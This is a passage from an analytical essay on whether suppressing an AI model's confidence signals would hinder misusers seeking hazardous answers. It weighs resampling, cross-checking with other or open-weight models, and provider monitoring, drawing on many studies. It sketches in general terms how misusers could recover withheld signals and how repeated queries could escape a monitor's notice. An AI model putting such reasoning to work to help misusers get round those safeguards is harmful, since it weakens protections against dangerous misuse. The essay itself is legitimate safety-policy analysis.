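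In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors varied and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. The AUROC can fall below chance because self-consistent errors show no disagreement, while some right answers do. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. Self-consistent errors may therefore make up a growing share of all errors as models improve.

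Tan and colleagues tested models that don't reason at length before answering, and sampled with relatively little randomness, which makes answers more alike. But reasoning may not remove the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) argues that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, so comparing samples misses them.

Suppression could have a lasting effect when a model repeats the same error, because its own confidence may still help detect the error when agreement between answers can't. Tan and colleagues also asked each model to judge its own answer and used the probability it gave to "True" as a score. On self-consistent errors, this score had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.75, depending on the model and question set, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 for semantic entropy. This is still a weak signal. Even the models' hidden states were less informative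 about these errors than about errors that varied between answers, so a developer can't withhold much information about them.

### What abstentions and prompts reveal

Kumaran and colleagues, whose experiments linked abstention to internal confidence, also measured GPT-4o's accuracy with and without the option to abstain. When it had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%. If its underlying answers stayed the same, it abstained on about 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right. An abstention was therefore only weak evidence that GPT-4o's best guess was wrong.

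One reason is that GPT-4o had no sharp confidence cut-off for abstaining. It abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%, and each 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstention by only about 12 points. The instructions also encouraged caution by falsely warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

A better prompt can make abstention much more informative. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that told models a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. The prompt also asked models to state their confidence and gave a short list of principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, the researchers asked for a best guess to see which errors the model had held back. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on factual questions, many of them obscure. The last column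 is *H* − *F* from the earlier calculation, here the share of wrong answers held back minus the share of right answers held back.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | *H* − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 0.04 |
| Permission to write "I don't know" | 29% | 22.0% | 0.35 |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 35.5% | 0.44 |
| Keeping the answers with the highest stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 0.48 |

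GPT-5 mini's ordinary answers contained almost no signal about their reliability, but changing the prompt produced a substantial one. Suppression would therefore have to work even when users ask for confidence, offer points for abstaining or set a threshold. The results don't show whether it could, because nobody had trained these models to withhold confidence. Prompts also work unevenly, and Llama 3 8B abstained on 99.8% of the questions when it was allowed to write "I don't know".

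A model may also decline to answer for reasons other than doubt. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked commercial models to recall particular words from well-known books, most of the refusals were about copyright. In a hazardous field, a user may be unable to tell whether a model didn't answer because it was unsure or because of a safety rule.

### The precedent from privacy research

Researchers have tested defences that hide a model's confidence without changing its answers, though for a different purpose. In *membership inference*, an attacker tries to learn whether a record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so high confidence suggests that the record was in the training data. Some defences therefore distort the confidence scores but leave the predicted label unchanged. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr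 and colleagues (2020) call this "confidence masking" in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that an attacker can estimate the hidden confidence from labels alone, by making small random changes to a record and counting how often the label stays the same. This works exactly for a simple linear classifier, which computes a score *w*·*x* + *b* for a record *x* and converts it into a confidence with a fixed increasing function. The distance from *x* to the point where the label flips is the size of the score divided by the length of *w*. Measuring that distance therefore gives an attacker the same information as seeing the confidence. The researchers expected the relationship to hold approximately in deep neural networks.

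The table shows how often attackers guessed membership correctly on four datasets, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. MemGuard is a published masking defence. The baseline attack uses a single label and guesses that a record wasn't in the training data if the model mislabels it. The label-only attack used 10,000 queries per record.

| Dataset | Baseline | Scores visible | Scores masked by MemGuard | Labels only |
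|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (hospital stays) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase (shopping) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location (check-ins) | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard reduced the score-based attack to chance but had no effect on the label-only attack, which recovered most or all of the lost accuracy on three datasets. On Adult, the 10,000 queries did not improve on the baseline. Choquette-Choo and colleagues explain that masking had looked effective because earlier evaluations used attackers who kept relying on the distorted scores. Researchers evaluating confidence suppression could make the same mistake if they tested only users who accept the model's stated confidence without checking it.

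Fewer queries were often enough. On a set of small images, about 2,500 queries per image, costing roughly $0.25, matched the best score-based attack, and fewer than 100 beat the baseline by 4 percentage points. However, average accuracy may overstate how well these attacks work. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes a one-query attack, reports that earlier label-only methods performed poorly at identifying members while keeping false alarms rare.

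The analogy with hazardous questions is imperfect because someone seeking hazardous knowledge may lack two advantages that the privacy attacker has. The privacy attacker already knows the right label for the record, and can practise on a model trained on similar data to learn how much stability indicates membership.

The attackers also have different goals. In membership inference, the attacker uses the model's confidence as evidence, so recovering it completes most of the task. A misuser wants to know whether an answer is true, and even a perfect estimate of the model's confidence would miss the errors it makes confidently. The privacy experiments also used small models that had overfitted their training data, and the attacks weakened as the training sets grew. These experiments are good evidence that hiding a score doesn't remove the information from a model's behaviour, but they don't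 show how useful that information would be to a misuser.

### The cost and exposure of repeated questions

Defenders of suppression can reply that sampling costs money and draws attention. According to Xi and colleagues, methods such as self-consistency and semantic entropy take about ten times as much computing as a single answer. The ten-answer task in the earlier calculation would require 100 answers at ten samples each. Even at 10 cents per answer, the total would be $10, which is unlikely to stop anyone whose alternative is a failed experiment. The cost matters more for long procedures, where the user has to break the text into many separate claims and ask about each.

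The risk of detection is a more serious deterrent. Someone who asks a hosted model about a weapon sends the provider a record of each request, so repeating the question creates more records. If a monitor had an independent 2% chance of flagging each request, it would flag at least one of ten requests 18% of the time and at least one of 100 requests 87% of the time. The real increase would probably be smaller, because an automated classifier will tend to treat near-identical questions alike, which means the chances aren't independent. A provider could look for repetition across an account, but honest users also regenerate answers, and researchers routinely run the same question many times.

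Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubted that query limits would stop membership inference, since an attacker can spread requests over several accounts. A limit might do more against hazardous questions, because the text of each question may reveal its purpose, whereas the records queried in their attack looked harmless. However, a misuser needs far fewer queries than the thousands their attack required. Monitoring has no effect on someone who runs an open-weight model privately.

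A developer could also try to remove the variation, for example by returning a stored answer whenever a user repeats a question, so that all answers look equally stable. But answers also change with the wording of the question. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) found inconsistency above 50% in models' answers across different prompts on tests such as Med-HALT, which covers medicine. They concluded that existing methods for detecting hallucinations "detect consistency, not correctness", so a user who asks many times in different ways still can't rule out a mistake that the model repeats.

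Resampling is a cheap but imperfect replacement for the withheld confidence signal. Withholding that signal while monitoring use is likely to hinder attackers who depend on a hosted model and fear detection. Without monitoring, withholding it mostly adds a small expense and removes any warning it could have provided about errors that recur across samples.

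## Checking answers against publications, other models and open-weight systems

An outside source can expose a mistake that a model repeats every time it is asked, as long as the source doesn't contain the same mistake. For someone without a laboratory or a test system, the obvious sources are published papers and other AI models.

### Publications

The hobbyist with the old sewing machine can look up its bobbin in the maker's manual. If the manual matches the assistant's answer, that answer is almost certainly right. This is an easy case, though, because the question has one short answer, the manual gives it, and the hobbyist can tell that the manual is for their machine.

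Scientific papers are less convenient. A methods section normally lists materials, settings and measurements, so a reader can confirm a name or a quantity. It seldom describes failed attempts, how a step should look halfway through, or handling that anyone trained in the field takes for granted. For some steps it may only cite an earlier paper. Two papers can give different correct values for the same setting because the experiments used different equipment. A reader who finds only one may reject a correct answer, or accept one that doesn't suit their own setup. The hobbyist would have the same trouble with a manual for a later version of the machine, sold under the same name but with a different bobbin. An experienced repairer would know to check the version number.

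The study of novices by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of how much published sources help. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory work, novices with only the internet scored 5.1% and experts scored 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. That is a short time to search the literature, and the scoring is strict, since a respondent must pick out every correct statement in a list. Even so, the answers evidently weren't easy to look up. The novices' scores without AI stayed largely flat as they spent more time on the questions.

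In one task, a long virology design problem, the researchers gave both groups of novices the paper it was based on. Novices with only the internet scored 58.2% and those with AI models scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This was the only one of the eight task sets on which the models didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices given the paper only had to read it, not search the literature. If so, models help novices largely by finding the relevant source, and a novice who already has that source may need neither the model nor its confidence. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help. An attacker would also have to pick the right paper unaided, which may be the harder step.

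A user can have an AI model read the publications instead. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, had three experienced biologists question early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. They found that it weighed conflicting publications well and flagged points where its sources differed. But it occasionally made a claim that the cited paper didn't support, and when they asked further questions, it repeated the false conclusion until they pointed out the error. The biologists knew the literature well enough to notice, but a novice who took the citation as confirmation probably wouldn't have. The testers spent only about 22 hours with the models and give no rate for such mistakes.

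Papers about software are better for checking answers, because a reader can rebuild the program and run it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which models rebuild biological AI tools from the papers that introduced them. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, recovered 82% of the tools' published performance on average. The missing 18% could come from gaps in the papers or from the model's mistakes.

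Reading publications costs little money, and its main drawback is the time it takes. It exposes the reader less than repeatedly questioning a hosted model, since a search for a paper looks like any student's search. Models also learn from published text, so if a model's wrong value came from a paper, a user who finds the same paper will think they have confirmed it.

### Why agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks

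Suppose the hobbyist puts a question with four possible answers to two assistants, A and B, and each is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, both are right with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. They give the same wrong answer with probability 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075. By Bayes' rule, an answer on which they agree is right with probability

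0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0075) ≈ 0.99.

Agreement would therefore cut the error rate from 15% to 1%. But real models tend to fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that both miss a question pick the same wrong option. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Nearly every pair of models on both leaderboards agreed more often than chance would predict.

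Choosing models from different companies helps only slightly. Models from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and about 2 points more often on Helm. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the Helm questions they both miss. The rate is about 74% when each model is one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy raises the rate only from 40% to 45%. One reason for the pattern may be that strong models mainly miss questions with a tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key could add to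 the effect, since two models that both give the true answer to a mislabelled question would count as sharing an error.

Those leaderboards cover older models, but the pattern also appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026). When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%, so a user who knew which model was best would have done better to ask it alone.

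At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If every question had four options, 15 random guesses would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is weaker evidence than the paper suggests that the models collectively have the answer.

A very large panel of models gives some protection against shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model missed. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on only one of these, and 36 did on six more. But few users would poll 37 models, and the weaker models would also dispute many right answers.

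To allow for correlated errors in the sewing-machine example, suppose that B fails on half of the questions A gets wrong, instead of 15%, and that when both fail, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on Helm. Both are right with probability 0.775, and they share a wrong answer with probability 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.045. An answer they agree on is now right with probability 0.775 / 0.82, or about 0.945. The table also shows the result if they give the same wrong answer 87% of the time when both fail, as in the Colombian test. The last column assumes that a task needs ten such answers and that the hobbyist can look up and correct every answer on which the assistants disagree.

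| B's errors | Wrong when A and B agree | Answers in dispute | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second assistant | 15% (A alone) | none | 20% |
| Independent of A's | 1.0% | 27% | 93% |
| Correlated, same wrong answer 60% of the time | 5.5% | 18% | 63% |
| Correlated, same wrong answer 87% of the time | 7.8% | 16% | 51% |

A second model whose errors correlate with the first's is much less useful than one with independent errors, but it is still quite useful. In the 60% case, disagreement flags 70% of A's wrong answers and 9% of its right ones. The difference between these two rates determined the peak value of a reliability signal in the earlier calculation. It is 0.61 in the 60% case and 0.48 in the 87% case, compared with 0.56 for JEV's own confidence on the biology questions. If two models fail together about as often as this example assumes, a second model could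 replace most or all of the signal that a developer had withheld.

That assumption matters a good deal, and Kim and colleagues' main figures can't show whether it holds, because they cover only the questions that both models missed. None of these three studies tested hazardous subjects. Comparing answers with a second model also shows only which answers need checking. When A and B disagree in the 60% case, each is right 42% of the time and neither is right 17% of the time, so someone who can't check further can do little better than choose between them at random.

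### How far open-weight models lag

Second opinions from open-weight models are the hardest for a developer to control, because a user can run these models without anyone seeing the questions. How useful they are for checking answers depends partly on how far they trail closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index of general capability, the gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

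The lag in hacking skills is probably somewhat longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, which require many successive steps, it matched one from about seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

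More recent results don't show the gap closing further. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, based on a different set of tests, puts the gap at 6–7 months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. A joint preliminary assessment by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, performed significantly below the most recent leading models on cyber tasks.

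AISI warns that its cyber results don't support inferences about other capabilities, so they can't be used to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology. Closed models' performance in biology is well documented. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 60% on a similar test of molecular biology. It scored 68% on World-Class Biology, which covers knowledge held by only a handful of specialists. It beat every human expert who had taken these tests.

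An estimate for open-weight models has to be indirect. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% on World-Class Biology in SecureBio's tests, excluding the roughly 16% of questions it refused. If GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 in biology too, it would trail GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released ten days after GLM-5.2, by about 12 percentage points. But CAISI based its overall comparison on software, cyber, mathematics and general science, and models that are level in those areas could still differ in specialist biology.

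The gap between open-weight and closed models varies with the kind of question. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, CAISI measured 91.4% for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and between 90.9% and 95.5% for three leading US models. On a set of science olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and the US models 79% to 83%. An open-weight model may therefore be nearly as good a second opinion as a closed one on questions with textbook answers, but it could be much worse on specialist questions.

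### Whether a weaker model can check a stronger one

An attacker may well get answers from a strong hosted model and check them with a weaker open-weight one. Suppose the strong model is right 95% of the time and the weak one 85%. Suppose too that the weak model also fails on 80% of the questions the strong one misses, and that when both fail, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. All of these numbers except the 60% are illustrative.

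When the strong and weak models agree, their answer is wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 5% for the strong model overall. They disagree on 13.6% of questions, and in those cases the strong model is right 81% of the time, the weak one 7% and neither 12%. A user who switched to the weak model's answer would usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. Disagreement is still a useful warning, since the strong model is wrong on 19% of the disputed questions, but those questions account for only about half of its errors.

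Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model's answers as the key for marking other models' answers. Every judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own were wrong.

This experiment probably understates what a weak model can do, because the judge's own answers were the only standard. Checking can be easier than answering, so a model that couldn't have found the right value might still detect an error in a calculation or a mismatch with the number in a quoted paper. How often this happens will depend on whether the strong model shows its working and whether the user can supply the paper.

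### Why one developer's suppression does not bind the others

If a developer withholds its model's confidence in an answer, a user can still ask another company's model how likely the answer is to be right. If that model is open-weight, the user can also read its token probabilities and hidden states. These signals depend on the other model's knowledge, so they will be least informative about answers that only the developer's stronger model could have given.

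If a leading developer withheld its model's confidence, this would therefore hinder attackers most on questions that its model can answer and open-weight models can't. For any given level of capability, it would work only until open-weight models caught up, which on current estimates takes 4 to 7 months. After that, an attacker could get both the answer and the confidence signal from a model that nobody supervises. The leading closed models would have improved by then, so there would always be some questions that they could answer and open-weight models couldn't.

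Withholding confidence would have a wider effect if every developer did it, but developers don't even agree on when to refuse a question. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested whether models refuse dangerous biology questions. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%, and every open-weight model tested refused less than half. Closed models also varied widely, with GPT-5.6 Sol refusing 66% of high-risk questions and the top performers more than 90%. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models it tested. CAISI didn't grade whether the answers were correct, so they may not be reliable.

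Cost is unlikely to stop anyone from using an open-weight model to check answers. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, based on the developers' advertised prices. Using an open-weight model privately is harder. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, which most individuals would have to rent, leaving a payment record even if nobody reads their questions. Someone who uses only their own computer has to accept a model that trails the leading ones. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading models within a year or less.

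### What novices did when they could compare models

Zhang and colleagues, from the AI company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, recruited 57 novices. Ten had backgrounds outside science and technology, in subjects such as English or philosophy. These ten worked through written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding or design task, either with AI or without it.

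The eight task sets covered laboratory troubleshooting, specialist knowledge and computer-based design, and nobody did laboratory work. Participants in the AI condition could use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Claude models and several others. They could also ask a Google research tool for one detailed report an hour. The other participants had the ordinary internet, with AI search summaries turned off.

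Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17% after statistical adjustment, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The study reports this as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63–6.87) is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4% for novices without AI and 31.0% for experts. In molecular biology, experts scored 32.5%, above the 25.3% for novices with AI. The experts had at most half an hour per question and the novices could take longer, so the comparisons with experts favor the novices.

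Models working alone sometimes scored much higher than the people using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, it scored 60.5% and the novices with AI scored 42.2%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. That result may be unreliable, because some participants had found questions from the test posted in full online and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

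The researchers coded the novices' written responses, largely using language models, and found that 83.1% of those with AI tried to verify what the models told them. About half (51.9%) expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Only 12% rated error detection as the most useful kind of help, but answers written with AI were 37 percentage points more likely to contain a correction of a major error. The size of this effect is very uncertain, since the confidence interval runs from 6 to 67 points. Zhang and colleagues think such corrections may explain more of the improvement than explanations or information gathering do.

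Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, but it fits the finding that participants did poorly compared with models working alone. A novice who compares several answers and then trusts their own judgement can easily discard the right one. The majority vote on Colombian law failed similarly, because many weaker opinions outvoted the best one.

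This study didn't isolate the value of cross-checking. To do that, researchers would have to give one group a single model and another group several. To measure the effect of withholding confidence, they would also have to hide the models' confidence from half of each group. Most participants doing written tasks were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good results, so they had less reason to keep checking than an attacker whose plan depended on the answer.

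Safeguards seem to have caused little trouble. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting dual-use information (information with both legitimate and harmful uses). The main text makes the weaker claim that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty, which would include people who never mentioned safeguards.

The participants' own confidence is better evidence on whether comparing models can replace a reliability signal. Novices with AI were more confident than those without it at every stage, and somewhat better calibrated, but both groups were badly overconfident. When novices said they were 100% sure, their average score was about 45% with AI and about 35% without it. The novices with AI had several models and many hours to compare them, and the researchers had not hidden the models' confidence from them.

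## Whether people check, and what a confidence cue changes

An attacker with a library, a search engine and several other AI models can check an answer but may not bother. If so, withholding a model's confidence could leave errors in place that a few minutes' work would have exposed. The closest evidence on whether people use the checks they have comes from experiments with ordinary people on health questions, trivia and shopping. Only some of these experiments let participants look answers up.

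### How often people check

Most chatbot users say they check answers at least sometimes. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults in May 2025 who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and 14 said they always did. Respondents most often looked for more information online, read the sources the chatbot gave or checked what other internet users had said. They least often asked the chatbot how confident it was or compared several chatbots.

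In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies to 368,644 chatbot answers from real conversations, each containing a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of cases, the user asked the chatbot to support its answer, asked whether the answer was right or disputed it. This figure undercounts checking, because someone who looked the answer up and found it correct would appear to have accepted it. Users questioned answers more often when the chatbot had expressed uncertainty, and the increase was slightly larger for checking than for disputing. The uncertainty may not have caused the increase, since chatbots may hedge more on answers that users would have questioned anyway.

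In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023 and let them use any resource they liked. One group saw no AI answers. The other three saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced two months earlier, chosen so that half were wrong. In two of those three groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

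| What participants saw | Final answers that were right | Questions on which they reported their own internet search |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 92.9% |
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 27.0% |

People who saw an AI answer mostly relied on it instead of searching, although a search would have helped. On the four questions the AI got wrong, people without AI answers were right 65% of the time, and people who saw its unhedged answers were right 33% of the time. Participants overstated how much they checked. Those with AI answers said they had used the linked sources on about two-thirds of the questions, but they clicked a link on only about a third. One said they assumed the answer was right if a link's title agreed with the AI.

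### A cue that marks the doubtful answer

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested whether people check more when they can see the model's uncertainty. They asked participants which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In a first experiment with 90 people, some used an ordinary search engine and others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, with up to ten queries per comparison. The last comparison included a car for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. On that comparison, 93% of the search-engine group chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI group. Nobody who received a wrong figure asked about it again, even though it was strikingly small for a car of that size.

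The second experiment varied the confidence cue among 120 recruits, who all used a tool built on GPT-3, an older model that returned token probabilities. One group saw plain text, a second saw measurements marked in red if their probability was 50% or less, and a third saw the red marks and also saw the more probable measurements in green. On the difficult comparison, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of the red-only group and 58% of the group that saw both colours.

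The follow-up queries explain most of the difference. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at people whose first query asked for the whole comparison. With plain text, 2 of 19 asked a meaningful follow-up when the answer was right, and 2 of 19 when it was wrong. With highlighting, 5 of 24 followed up on the easier comparison and 15 of 31 on the difficult one. So with highlighting, people checked more often where it was needed, as selective checking requires, but about half of them still didn't follow up on the difficult comparison.

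The numbers are small, and the conditions favoured the cue. The researchers chose a comparison on which the model was likely to be wrong and unsure. They also gave the model the correct measurements for every query after the first, so asking again produced the right answer. An ordinary model may repeat its error when asked again.

### Hedges that carry no information

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the hedges appeared at random on right and wrong answers, so they didn't indicate which answers to doubt. First-person hedges still raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%; the smaller gain from impersonal hedges wasn't statistically significant. People evidently benefited from trusting the AI less in general, which makes sense because it was wrong half the time.

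The benefit would probably disappear with a more accurate model. Among participants who saw first-person hedges, a hedge raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 points when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, random hedges would help only when the AI was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. JEV, the model used in the earlier calculation, was wrong 15% of the time in biology, so random hedges would slightly lower its users' accuracy there. This is a rough estimate, because the two effects come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions.

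The wording of an answer strongly affects how many people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared opening phrases for answers in a simulated trivia task. 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's".

A developer who flattens a model's confidence therefore has to choose whether it sounds sure or unsure of every answer. Either way, users can't use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. But sounding sure encourages them to accept errors, while sounding unsure encourages them to look elsewhere.

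### When a cue replaces a check

A visible confidence signal can also reduce checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, ran an experiment similar to Kim and colleagues', with 192 people who did not have medical jobs and answers from GPT-4o mini. Participants could open links in the answers or use a Google search panel, and the researchers logged both. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step or a colour for each word.

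People who saw scores for each step checked less than those who saw no scores. They opened links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched on 25% instead of 34%. They were more likely to check when the AI was wrong than when it was right, but the accuracy of final answers did not differ significantly among the four groups, ranging from 62% to 66%. Colouring individual words made people agree with the AI more often, even though half of its answers were wrong.

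Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the models' uncertainty estimates may have been too poor to help, since models are often confident when wrong. If so, withholding such estimates would make users check more without making them less accurate, which is close to the opposite of what a developer would want from suppression.

Some people also misunderstand what a model's confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and found that several gave conflicting definitions of it within one conversation. One participant took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A user who thinks this way might check answers more often if the chatbot stopped showing its confidence.

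### Doubting an answer without having a better one

Even an accurate confidence signal has limited value to someone who can't act on it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely AI answers were to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions, and from GPT-4o mini on trivia. The researchers told participants to use their own knowledge and the AI's response for the multiple-choice questions, and not to look anything up in the trivia experiments.

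The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. Measured from chance (0.5), the explanations therefore conveyed between a third and two-fifths of the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People also overestimated how often the models were right, and longer explanations made them more confident but no better at judging the answers.

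The effect of suppression depends on what users would otherwise see. If a model's ordinary explanations already leave out most of its uncertainty, removing the remaining hedges withholds little. Suppression would withhold much more from users of a model trained to report its confidence well. The models studied are old, however, and newer ones may convey their uncertainty better.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that sounded sure, somewhat sure or unsure. To estimate the effect of an honest tone, they selected the cases where the tone happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where people also had to give their own answer, their answers were no more accurate. Without outside help, they had no better answer to replace one they doubted. Across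 all the multiple-choice experiments, when people overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

A much larger trial, led by the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, also found that people had trouble using AI advice. Researchers gave nearly 1,300 people medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. One randomly assigned group used chatbots, while a control group used other sources, such as online searches or their own judgement. The chatbot users made no better decisions than the control group, although the models did well on medical tests by themselves.

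According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, chatbots in the trial often gave a mix of good and bad information, and users struggled to tell which was which. A confidence cue might have helped them do so. But participants also often didn't know what information to give the chatbot, and slight changes in a question produced very different answers. The trial didn't vary the confidence cue, so it can't show how much a better one would have helped.

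### Two opposite effects of withholding the signal

Withholding a reliability signal can leave errors unnoticed, as it did for most people who saw plain text in the car experiment. It can also lead a cautious user to check everything. Which happens depends partly on how often the user thinks the model is wrong. Suppose checking an answer is 10% as burdensome as missing an error. By the earlier calculation, a user who knows that 15% of the answers are wrong will check them all, but one who believes that only 5% are wrong will check none.

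In the earlier task that needs ten correct biology answers, both users succeed 84% of the time if they have the signal and check only the doubtful answers. Without the signal, the trusting user succeeds 20% of the time and the cautious user 100%.

Withholding the signal from a mixed group of users would lower their average success rate only if more than about one in five responded by checking nothing. This assumes that everyone who sees the signal acts on it. If half of them ignored it and checked nothing, as about half of the highlighting users did on the difficult car comparison, the average success rate with the signal would be 52%, and withholding it would lower that rate only if more than three in five users responded by checking nothing.

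In the car experiment, 17 of the 19 plain-text users asked no meaningful follow-up, which puts the group well past both thresholds. Withholding the AI's confidence would work as intended for people who behave like them, but it could fail for a group with many cautious users.

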